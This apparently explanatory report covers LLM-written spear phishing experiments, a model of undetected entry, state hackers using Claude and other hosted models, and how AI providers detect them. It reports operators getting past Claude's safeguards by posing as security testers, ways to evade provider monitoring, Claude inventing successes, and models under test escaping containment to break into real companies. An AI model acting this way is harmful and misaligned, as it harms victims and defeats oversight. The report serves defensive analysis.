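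Looser matching rules would create the opposite error. Unrelated attackers who use the same language model may send similar emails, and analysts might mistake them for one attacker. To measure how much such mistakes can distort estimates, Theodoro matched log records by the agent's recorded actions instead of by an exact identification number. In one of two test environments, the share of intervals that contained the true number fell from 95% to 40%.

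Short-lived domains also give each company less time to notice an attack. In the original example, A finds 30% of attacks and B finds 20%. If both rates fell to a tenth of those levels, the lists would shrink to about six and four entries, and the expected overlap to 0.12. The lists would usually share no entries, so the companies would have no usable estimate even though they were missing almost all the attacks.

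The recipient's address is the one detail an attacker cannot vary so freely, because a spy who wants to read a particular diplomat's email has to write to that diplomat. Matching by recipient would therefore work even if every message and domain were unique. But it would count people attacked rather than attacks by one group, since a second group such as COLDWASTREL may write to the same people.

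## Experiments and a model of automated spear phishing

Since 2024, researchers have measured how often people click on links in phishing emails that AI systems researched and wrote. But to get in unnoticed, an attacker also needs the email filter and the recipients who don't click to raise no alarm. The experiments provide much less evidence about that, so estimates of the chance of an undetected break-in rely on a mathematical model from 2022.

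### A test on 101 volunteers

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, which dates from the autumn of 2024. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists around universities. They told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails, but did not mention phishing or say that they would record clicks.

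Each volunteer gave their university and field of work. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for that person and usually read two to five pages, such as personal websites and social media profiles. It then wrote a profile covering the person's projects, interests and colleagues. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the profile to write an email with a link. The system sent the email and recorded any click. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

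The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to receive one of four kinds of email. The last column of the table gives the whole numbers that match the published percentages.

| Email | How the researchers made it | Click rate | People who clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary spam, toned down until email programs stopped blocking it | 12% | 3 of 26 |
| Human expert | One invitation to join a research project, written for the whole group | 54% | 13 of 24 |
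| AI alone | A separate email for each person, with no human help | 54% | 14 of 26 |
| AI with human help | The same, but a person could correct the profile or the email | 56% | 14 of 25 |

With groups this small, the true click rate for the fully automated emails could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 73%. That range is enough to show that they did better than the control email, but not that they did as well as the experts' email. Even larger groups would not show that AI can match a spy who spends days studying one target, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI system wrote to each person individually.

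The saving in labour is clearer. In four trial runs, a person needed about 34 minutes to research a target and write the email. The automated system needed no human time and about four cents of computing per email. At these rates, 300 individually written emails would take a person 170 hours, while the system would produce them for $12. Such a system could easily have produced Star Blizzard's 2026 mailings of tens or hundreds of emails.

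Heiding and colleagues also estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. That figure depends on how many clicks lead to a payment. They found no credible data on this, so they used conversion rates from online marketing, which have a median of 2.35%.

The click rates that many readers know as Microsoft's are the same as Heiding and colleagues' results, and Microsoft (2025) lists their paper among the references in its *Digital Defense Report 2025*. A Microsoft summary of current threats gives the rates as 54% for automated AI phishing and 12% for "standard attempts". This comparison therefore rests on 52 volunteers, of whom 17 clicked. In the summary, the rates appear beside a figure based on 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts, which Microsoft did monitor, so a reader could easily assume that the company had also measured the click rates among its customers.

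In June 2026, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) published a journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. It reports the same numbers from the same 101 people, so it is not a second experiment that confirms the first.

### Larger tests and lower click rates

A much larger experiment produced a less dramatic result. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to the 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's security training. Given only an email address, their system searched the web for it, summarised the first five pages returned in a profile, chose a suitable invented sender and wrote the email.

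The researchers ran small open-weight models on their own hardware because an attacker who wanted secrecy would avoid cloud services. Such an attack would leave no logs with a cloud provider.

Of the 3,310 people who were sent a personalised AI email, 10.0% clicked. Phishing emails that were the same for every recipient had a click rate of 3.9%, and it made little difference whether a person or an AI wrote them. A security researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets achieved the highest click rate, 24.2%.

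Among similar people, personalisation by AI raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. Czybik and colleagues sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who had an online presence, and 5.9% of those whose email arrived clicked, compared with 10.4% for personalised AI emails. They conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but that comparison is between different kinds of people, because most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the web search had found nothing.

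Several differences could explain why the click rate was 10% in Braunschweig and 54% in the earlier test. The Braunschweig employees had received a warning about phishing training at least a week before. Heiding's volunteers had supplied details about themselves and were expecting emails, and many were students who might welcome a research project. The Braunschweig models were also weaker. In a small trial with consenting volunteers, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles than their local models.

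The human researcher's advantage may shrink for the same reason. Its size is also uncertain because, with 99 delivered emails, the human's true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 33%. Even the low end is well above the AI's rate, and this time the human had studied each target individually.

People with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the others, at 6.3% compared with more than 12%. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles more heavily, so the emails contained fewer recognisable details. People with a large online presence may also be more wary, as their slightly lower click rates on generic emails suggest, though that difference could be chance. Either explanation would make automated phishing less effective against the diplomats and academics whom Star Blizzard prefers to target, at least with models of this quality.

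Phishing emails from inside the target's own organisation have also worked well. According to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), a study of about 9,000 people at a large university found that such emails were as effective when written by AI as when written by communications professionals.

None of these experiments used the strongest models of 2026. Current agents can search more thoroughly and are less likely to mistake someone else for the target, so the published click rates for AI are probably lower than those agents would achieve.

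### Clicking, reporting and deleting

A phishing email that fails can still hurt the attacker's chances if the recipient reports it and so warns the organisation, rather than just deleting it. The Braunschweig experiment could not measure this difference because the briefing had told employees to delete anything suspicious.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working Americans to describe their jobs, a colleague and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each participant, using four levels of detail. The simplest mentioned only the workplace, and the most detailed drew on the colleague and the project. Participants rated each email and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

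With each extra level of detail, the odds that a participant would choose to click rose by 28%, so they roughly doubled between the simplest emails and the most detailed. Among participants who would not click, fewer chose to report the more detailed emails and more chose to delete them. Better personalisation could therefore help an attacker by attracting more clicks and producing fewer warnings. Wrong or vague details had the opposite effect and made people suspicious.

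The participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, and what people say they would do is a poor predictor of how often they do it, so the survey is better evidence for the direction of these changes than for their size.

### What filters can recognise

Many email filters check for phrases, links or senders that someone has already reported. When Heiding and colleagues prepared their control email, email programs blocked the original spam, often because it contained text or links that other people had reported. A system that writes a new email for every target leaves these filters no repeated text to match, and Heiding and colleagues conclude that language models make this kind of detection obsolete.

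The results from Braunschweig partly support them. For the click test, the university had set its filter to let the emails through. When the researchers tested the filter on their attacks, it flagged one of 3,949 emails. It caught practically none of the emails when each one was different.

The system varied the text of the emails but chose each sender from a list of 12 invented people, so each name would have appeared on about 275 of the 3,310 personalised emails on average. Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that a filter could have used these names to find the campaign. Varying the text costs an attacker almost nothing, but each new domain or sender account takes some money or effort. "Obsolete" is therefore too strong a word for filters that also compare senders, domains and links.

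A filter could also use a language model to judge an email's purpose, without comparing it to earlier emails. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious 381 emails were. It flagged 97% of the 363 phishing emails, including all nine written by human experts, and none of the 18 legitimate ones.

Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms would be rare. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate email would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing that test. Even a 1% rate would produce 100 false alarms a day at an organisation that receives 10,000 legitimate emails daily, and staff might soon start to ignore them. Claude also often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion. That clue is weaker when the attacker writes from an account on a hacked but genuine website, as Star Blizzard has done since March 2026.

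### The chance of getting in unnoticed

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) presents a simple model of a phishing campaign against one organisation. The attacker sends N messages. Each has a probability p of getting a click, h of being reported by its recipient and m of being flagged by a machine. The attacker succeeds if at least one person clicks and no recipient or machine raises an alarm about any of the messages.

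The chance that a message gets no click is 1 − p, so the chance that all N get none is (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one click is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A message escapes both kinds of alarm with probability (1 − h)(1 − m), and all N messages escape with probability

[(1 − h)(1 − m)]ᴺ

The chance of an undetected entry is the chance of at least one click multiplied by the chance of no alarm. For phishing without AI, Lohn and Jackson assume a click rate of 3%, a human alarm rate of 1.5% and a machine alarm rate of 1%. With 26 messages, the chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.97²⁶, or 55%, and the chance of no alarm is about 0.975²⁶, or 52%. The chance of an undetected entry is therefore 28%.

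| Messages sent | Someone clicks | Nobody raises an alarm | Undetected entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 98% | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 78% | 20% |
| 26 | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| 50 | 78% | 28% | 22% |
| 100 | 95% | 8% | 8% |

The attacker does best with 26 messages. Each new message helps only if all the earlier ones have failed to get a click, so it adds less to the chance of a click than the one before. But every message reduces the chance of escaping notice by the same 2.5%. At 26 messages the two effects are almost equal, and after that the attacker loses more from the added risk of an alarm than they gain from the added chance of a click.

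Lohn and Jackson then change the inputs to represent two possible effects of AI. In one, AI writes as well as a human spear phisher, which raises the click rate tenfold and makes people less likely to report the emails. In the other, automated detection also improves.

| Scenario | Click rate | Human alarm rate | Machine alarm rate | Best number of messages | Undetected entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
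| No AI | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 26 | 28% |
| AI writes as well as a human spear phisher | 30% | 0.5% | 1% | 9 | 84% |
| The same, with better detection | 30% | 0.5% | 25% | 2 | 28% |

The rise to 84% comes from better messages, not more of them. A person can write nine good emails in a day, so a skilled group already attacking an organisation gains little from automation. Lohn and Jackson therefore suspect that people overestimate AI's effect on phishing. They see more danger for organisations that nobody would previously have bothered to attack individually. At 34 minutes per email, writing nine researched emails to each of 1,000 small NGOs would take one person about 5,100 hours, or nearly three years of work. An automated system could write them for a few hundred dollars.

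Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that the inputs are rough assumptions. The Braunschweig experiment provides newer values for the click rate (10%) and the machine alarm rate (1 in 3,949), but none for the human reporting rate, so the next table uses three possible values.

| Human alarm rate per message | Best number of messages | Undetected entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 29 | 82% |
| 1.5% | 20 | 65% |
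| 5% | 11 | 39% |

The attacker's chances fall by more than half between the first row and the last, although the emails get just as many clicks. An organisation could therefore gain a great deal by persuading staff to report suspicious emails instead of deleting them. Experiments that record only clicks omit how often staff report the emails, which is one of the most important measurements.

### When alarms are not independent

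In the model, each message has an independent chance of triggering the filter. This assumption is doubtful because filters often classify messages by features that many of them share. If all the emails come from one domain, for example, the filter may flag all of them or none.

The model's most reassuring result, the fall from 84% to 28% with better detection, depends heavily on this assumption. If the improved filter instead has a 25% chance of recognising the whole campaign and otherwise misses every message, sending more emails no longer increases the risk from the filter. The attacker's best choice is then 12 messages, with a 70% chance of undetected entry. A filter that catches a quarter of all phishing emails could therefore offer strong protection or very little, depending on whether the emails it misses are spread across campaigns or concentrated in particular ones.

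The model also assumes that one alarm is enough for defenders to find all the other messages, which works well when the emails share a template. If 300 people receive the same email and one reports it, the security team can search for its subject line and delete the other 299 copies. But if every email has its own subject, text and sender, the same search finds only the reported email.

Lohn and Jackson justify treating the messages as independent by imagining that AI writes each one individually. But writing messages individually also makes a report of one less likely to expose the others. Lohn and Jackson note that defenders may not be able to find the rest of the messages, and they encourage others to try different versions of the model.

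At the opposite extreme, an alarm would expose only the message that caused it, so the attacker would succeed if anyone clicked on a message that raised no alarm. With the model's figures for AI writing and better detection, the probability that a given message is clicked and raises no alarm is 0.3 × 0.746, or about 22%. The chance that at least one of N messages succeeds in this way is 1 − (1 − 0.224)ᴺ.

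| Messages sent | One alarm exposes every message | One alarm exposes only that message |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 40% |
| 5 | 19% | 72% |
| 10 | 5% | 92% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 99% |

In the last column, sending more messages never hurts the attacker. With 20 messages, it is almost certain that somebody will raise an alarm and that the attacker will also get a click that nobody notices. The organisation would know about the attack but could think the attack had been stopped. A published count would include the attack but might omit the victim.

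Real campaigns fall somewhere between these extremes. In Braunschweig, one report could have exposed all the emails from the same invented sender, about a twelfth of the total. Citizen Lab linked Star Blizzard's attacks by the format of its PDFs, even though each PDF had a different domain. A security team that cannot find the other emails can still warn all staff about unexpected invitations, and some employees may then report emails they had ignored. Unique messages make detection by similarity harder, especially if the attacker also varies everything else carefully.

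In a later paper, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose Bayesian networks, which could represent these connections because they let the probability of one event depend on others. The paper uses AI-assisted phishing as its example. In such a network, a shared domain could raise both the chance that the filter flags a message and the chance that one alarm exposes the rest. The network would still need realistic reporting rates, which the click experiments do not provide.

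### From a click to a stolen mailbox

A click alone does not give the attacker access. On Star Blizzard's fake login pages, the target also had to type a password and often a one-time code, and some people would have stopped there. Heiding and colleagues left this step for future work. Their marketing figure of 2.35% is for online shopping, and there is no good reason to think it applies to phishing. If it did, a 54% click rate would mean that only 1.3% of emails succeeded, which shows how far a click rate could be above the success rate.

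The model also leaves out this step, as well as the timing of alarms. It counts an alarm as a success for the defenders even if it comes after the click. Star Blizzard used stolen codes immediately, so if someone reported the email an hour later, the security team might find it only after the attackers had copied the mailbox.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic for defenders. It covers only alarms about the emails, and an organisation may still notice a strange login or a large download afterwards. The chance of staying unnoticed is therefore lower than the 84% chance of getting in unnoticed. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the Braunschweig researchers work, their study recommends stricter containment measures because some accounts will eventually be compromised by personalised phishing. Those measures could limit the damage from a break-in that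 every filter and recipient had missed.

The 84% figure also applies only if the attacker would accept any of the nine people as a victim. A spy who wants one particular ambassador's email cannot make up for the ambassador's caution by writing to eight others. With the same inputs, a single message has about a 30% chance of undetected success. The spy can try again later, but each attempt gives the ambassador another chance to become suspicious.

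All the experiments that measured clicks used a single email containing a link. Star Blizzard often sends a link only after the target has replied. These experiments do not show whether people would trust an AI agent more after several messages or begin to notice its mistakes.

The people in these experiments also differ from the usual targets of espionage. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) explains that testing such emails on the people they target would raise serious ethical concerns. Participants in its user study therefore rated AI-written emails or real phishing emails, and the study did not measure whether the intended targets would fall for them. A tenth of the Braunschweig employees clicked even though they had received a general warning. An exiled journalist who knows that Russian intelligence is interested in their work would probably be more careful and more likely to report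 an attempt. A retired diplomat with a private email account might be equally suspicious but have no security team to tell.

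## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discovered that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published two months later, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

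The hackers looked for flaws in the targets' systems, whereas Star Blizzard used phishing. The campaign matters here because the evidence came from an AI company's own records rather than from a victim's inbox or computer. Anthropic had "high confidence" in the attribution, according to The Stack, but did not publish the evidence behind it, so it is hard for outsiders to assess. China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking.

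### How people and Claude divided the work

An operator first entered a target. Software the group had built then divided the attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, which worked on many targets at once. The operators got around Claude's safeguards by misrepresenting the attack as legitimate security testing.

Claude mapped the target's systems, searched for a weakness and prepared a way to exploit it. It then wrote a report and waited for an operator to approve the break-in. After that, it collected passwords and other credentials, worked out which systems they gave access to, and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. The group relied mostly on open-source tools that professional security testers also use.

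Anthropic gives two examples of how long each side worked.

| Task | Claude | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Find a weakness, break in and explore the internal systems | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Copy a database and sort its contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the number and speed of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second, but it does not explain what it counts as a unit of work. In the two examples, people account for about 3 to 5% of the working time if the shortest human times are paired with the shortest times for Claude. The examples may leave out work such as choosing targets and building the software.

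People still made the main decisions, choosing the targets, approving the break-ins, authorising the use of stolen credentials and deciding which data to take. An operator who spends ten minutes approving a break-in does little of the work but could prevent it by refusing. At ten minutes of an operator's time for every four hours of Claude's work, one person could in principle supervise 24 such tasks at once, which helps to explain how the group could pursue about 30 organisations.

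Claude also claimed successes it had not achieved, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. By 2026 some attackers had partly solved this problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose system retested its agents' findings before adding them to a report.

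False claims are also a problem for investigators, because a count of every break-in that Claude reported would include some that never happened. Anthropic says it validated the handful it published but doesn't explain how. The validation makes the figure more credible as a minimum, but there may have been other break-ins that Anthropic could not confirm.

### Who noticed the campaign

Anthropic found the campaign through activity on its own service, when the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. The campaign was already under way by then, but Anthropic does not say when it started, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the hackers went unnoticed. In the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned the accounts it found, warned affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities.

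Anthropic does not say whether any of the victims had already noticed the attacks. Its warnings to them are not evidence either way, since a company would probably warn victims whether or not they knew. Some targets may have recorded the group's scans without recognising them as espionage, because systems connected to the internet receive scans all the time. The case therefore shows that an AI company can discover a campaign against many organisations from its own records, but not that the victims would have missed it.

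Automation probably made the campaign easier for Anthropic to detect, because the group sent thousands of requests at a speed no person could match. A hacker who asked Claude for help with a few pieces of code each day would have been harder to notice, though they would also have achieved less.

Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so the 30 targets don't include any other organisations the hackers may have attacked by hand or with another company's model. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams after collecting the intelligence it wanted. In the database example, Claude created an extra user account so that the hackers could return. Banning the hackers from Claude does not remove such an account. If the other teams worked without Claude, only the victims or their security companies could have noticed what they did next.

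Anthropic wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models", though it had no records from other companies' models to support that. Google and Microsoft have since described state groups using AI in similar ways, so the guess looks better supported now than it did in November 2025.

### What the critics said

Many security researchers were unimpressed, mainly because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as internet addresses, domains or file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own records. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont made this complaint in a CyberScoop article and added that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things" that existing tools could detect. A consultant quoted by The Stack summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of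 Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) notes that some critics called the report "made up".

Without published indicators, an organisation that Anthropic had not warned had nothing to search for and could not find out whether the same hackers had been inside its systems. A list of the group's internet addresses might have revealed more victims and would have let other researchers test the attribution. Anthropic shared information with authorities and industry partners, so some defenders may have received such a list privately.

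Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the report, because saying that Claude can do the work of a team of hackers advertises its abilities, and Anthropic used the report to recommend that security teams try AI for defence. But it also admitted that a foreign state had used its product for espionage and that the product had made up results. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it does not make it likely that the company invented the attack.

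The complaint that the campaign wasn't new is partly a misunderstanding. Beaumont said that the attackers "aren't inventing something new", in an Ars Technica article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Anthropic had said much the same about the group's tools, but it considered the small amount of human work the attack needed to be new. Beaumont's point about existing defences is more useful, because it may explain why the group got into only a handful of about 30 targets. Some researchers also doubted that agents could carry out multi-step attacks without human help. Anthropic's 2026 cases count against that objection, since they include agents that worked on several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision.

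Anthropic's September 2026 report partly addresses the main complaint by listing indicators for several of the groups it covers. The report also acknowledges that none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique, and argues that AI has changed their cost.

### What provider logs miss

GTG-1002 used a hosted model through accounts that Anthropic could examine. Attackers can make provider logs much less informative even without switching to open-weight models.

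Attackers can take the simple precaution of dividing their work between several companies' models. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said that investigators then get "just a glimpse" of how attackers use any one model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group whose tool pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models.

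How well an attacker can hide by dividing requests between companies depends on how those companies look for misuse. Suppose an attack takes 9,000 requests, and each has a 1 in 3,000 chance of prompting an investigation. A company that receives them all has a 95% chance of noticing the attack (1 − (2,999/3,000)⁹⁰⁰⁰). If the attacker divides the requests equally between three companies, each has a 63% chance, but the chance that at least one of them notices is still 95%. The attacker's only gain is that a company that notices sees just a third of the attack.

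But if companies investigate only customers who send more than 5,000 requests, a single company handling the whole attack would notice it, while three companies receiving 3,000 requests each would all miss it. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because of its sustained activity, which suggests that dividing the work among companies could have made the group considerably harder to detect. Companies could counter this by comparing suspicious accounts with one another.

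Attackers can also use somebody else's account. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 organisations. For a month the hacktivist ran Claude entirely on stolen API keys, which are credentials that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. By switching between keys, the hacktivist mixed malicious requests with those of the keys' real owners. When this happens, the provider has a record of the attack, but under an innocent customer's account. The owner may notice an unexpected bill, but criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters still used one stolen key for about three weeks.

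New accounts can serve a similar purpose. Google saw another China-linked group try to use a script that registers paid accounts and immediately cancels them. An attacker who changes accounts this often leaves little history in any of them.

Finally, the companies decide what to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the "most notable and novel" it found rather than typical misuse, so their number doesn't show how common such attacks are. The cases cover activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so it may have published the oldest about nine months after stopping it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), its threat report for June, is entirely about propaganda, but that doesn't mean OpenAI had stopped finding hackers who used ChatGPT for phishing.

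### Will attackers leave hosted models?

Attackers can see from every published case that an AI company may be watching them, which gives them a reason to move to open-weight models. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasised Chinese open-weight models that operators run locally. Phishing is well suited to this move because it does not need the strongest models, as the Braunschweig experiment showed.

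The counter-argument is that attackers will accept the risk as long as hosted models are clearly better. The two Chinese propaganda operations in OpenAI's June report partly support this. Their operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, even though they could have used Chinese models. OpenAI found this ironic but could not explain it, and convenience may have mattered as much as quality.

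Criminals have worked harder to get access to hosted models. One Russian-speaking attacker stole several AI companies' keys from a single vendor, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The attacker wanted an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get access to it, all of which failed. Google also describes a market in tools for getting anonymous access to the most capable paid models. These attackers responded to monitoring by staying on hosted services and hiding there.

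But nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that can see only the attackers who still use their models. If nine out of ten espionage groups had already moved to open-weight models, Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports would still be full of groups using Claude and ChatGPT. A steady supply of cases shows only that some attackers have stayed.

The comparison also depends on which hosted models attackers can get help from. Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none on its most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class. Anthropic may have missed some misuse, but if its safeguards do keep attackers away from the strongest models, an open-weight model only has to match the weaker ones to be an attractive replacement.

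Attackers can use different models for different tasks. A spy could write phishing emails with a local model and search for unknown software flaws with a hosted one, because a stronger model helps more there. Phishing would then disappear from AI companies' logs first, and the companies could report less of it even as attackers sent more.

### One Russian campaign, three accounts

The most detailed case of AI-assisted phishing by a state group in 2026 involves a group Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic connects it to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Midnight Blizzard is separate from Star Blizzard, which works for the FSB, but GTG-20006 used some of the same tricks as Star Blizzard, including linking victims' WhatsApp accounts to devices it controlled and using ClickFix to install malware.

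The hackers had automated most of their phishing. Their AI agents researched and registered domains, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins. People chose the targets and stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. Other agents tested the group's malware against security products and, if it was recognised, rewrote it until it no longer was. Star Blizzard had needed five days to replace its LOSTKEYS malware after Google described it. Anthropic warns that attackers with such a system could, at least in theory, change their tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them. Published indicators of malware would then go out of date sooner, although victims could still use them to search old records.

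GTG-20006 mainly used device code phishing. The attacker starts a login to a real Microsoft account service, receives a short code and persuades the victim to enter it on Microsoft's own website, which approves the attacker's login. A victim who checks the web address will find nothing wrong, because the site is real. The group also turned off read receipts in the WhatsApp accounts it had taken over, so that victims would not notice someone else reading their messages.

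Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and found that the group had taken email from at least eight organisations. The group had also broken into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which let it redirect guests to its own servers. Two other companies investigated these hotel attacks.

*DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* (Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues), published by the security company ReliaQuest, described how hackers had used hotel networks in the United States, India and Saudi Arabia to get into business travellers' Microsoft accounts. Eight days later, Microsoft (2026) published a longer account of the same campaign, which it named CaptiveCrunch.

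| | Capraro and colleagues | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 23 July 2026 | 31 July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Main evidence described | Network traffic and the attackers' web pages | Malware and the attackers' control software | Use of Claude |
| Earliest date given | June 2026 for the hotel attacks | May 2026 for the hotel attacks, February for related phishing | None |
| Likely attacker | Methods resemble those of APT28, part of Russian military intelligence | A branch of Midnight Blizzard | A group linked to Midnight Blizzard |
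| Role of AI | Not mentioned | Supported "a significant portion" of operations | Used at every stage |

A researcher compiling a list of attacks on 24 July would have recorded a campaign with no known use of AI and a possible link to Russian military intelligence. By the end of September, the researcher would have recorded the same campaign as an AI-assisted operation by a different Russian service. Capraro and colleagues had not made a mistake. They stopped short of naming APT28 as the attacker, noted that these hackers seemed less careful than that group, and had no evidence of what the hackers had typed into an AI model. Microsoft found detailed comments in the malware's code, which suggested that an AI had helped to write it.

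The agreement between Microsoft and Anthropic is weaker confirmation than two independent findings would be. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and Anthropic described its attribution as consistent with what others had already published. Neither company says who discovered the campaign.

### Did any victim notice first?

Google's reports cover many groups more briefly. The February edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025, when hackers were already using AI to research targets and deceive them more efficiently. The May edition describes hackers who asked models for the staff structure and business partners of large companies, which would help them write convincing phishing emails. One tried to find out which computer a particular person used and asked for photographs of the person using it. Many such questions look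 like ordinary research, so even a company that reads its logs carefully could miss them. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by September, Google saw attackers moving from simple prompts to more autonomous use of AI in real operations.

Besides its logs, Google uses Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and its own analysis of malware. It concluded that AI had helped write two malicious programs used against Ukrainian organisations, because both contained large amounts of pointless code. One checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places.

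Evidence from security companies can also help identify misuse in an AI company's records. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study of phishing by China-linked hackers, describes activity that overlapped with that of groups Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. Someone had reportedly used the same email address to register a ChatGPT account and to send phishing messages. A companion study, also called *Cyber Operation* (2025), connects Korean-language accounts to spear phishing of South Korean diplomatic missions, which the security company Trellix had reported. Security companies had therefore recognised some of these attacks without the AI company's records.

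None of the cyberattacks in Anthropic's September report, Google's May report or Microsoft's account of CaptiveCrunch is described as first noticed by a victim. The clearest example of an outside tip involved propaganda rather than a cyberattack. Anthropic found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after the research project All Eyes on Wagner alerted it. But companies write mostly about their own discoveries and have little reason to mention that a victim already knew. Some of the organisations that hired Mandiant had presumably noticed something wrong.

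AI companies could find out how often victims notice break-ins by asking each victim they warn whether it already knew, and publishing the totals without names. If three victims out of ten had known, the true share could be from about 7% to 65%. With 30 out of 100, the range would narrow to between 21% and 40%. As with other overlapping lists, AI companies and victims would probably both catch the most careless attackers, so the result would tend to overstate how often victims notice. It also wouldn't cover attackers who use open-weight models.

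## AI models that broke into real companies during tests

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into real companies while testers were measuring how well the models could hack. The models reached the internet because testers had left a connection open, deliberately or by mistake, or because the models found unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them.

These accidents matter because an AI company could find the break-ins in its own records, without relying on victims to report them, and then ask the victims whether they already knew. Anthropic published whether two of the organisations had known, but it did not publish this for victims of the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude.

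The break-ins fall outside the usual definition of a cyberattack because nobody meant to harm the companies. But to someone monitoring the victim's systems, a login with a stolen password looks the same whether it comes from a spy or an AI model being tested.

### What Anthropic found in its old tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests for similar accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Claude broke into a real organisation in six of them, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six break-ins were at the same organisation, so there were three known victims.

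The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and by 30 July it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything. Anthropic does not date the three cases separately, so these two organisations may have had almost four months to notice, or much less.

All the tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In one, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, stole credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found its one victim, a company whose website exposed its own credentials.

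In the third case, the attack was detected but still succeeded. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where Python programmers download software. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the company's scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems.

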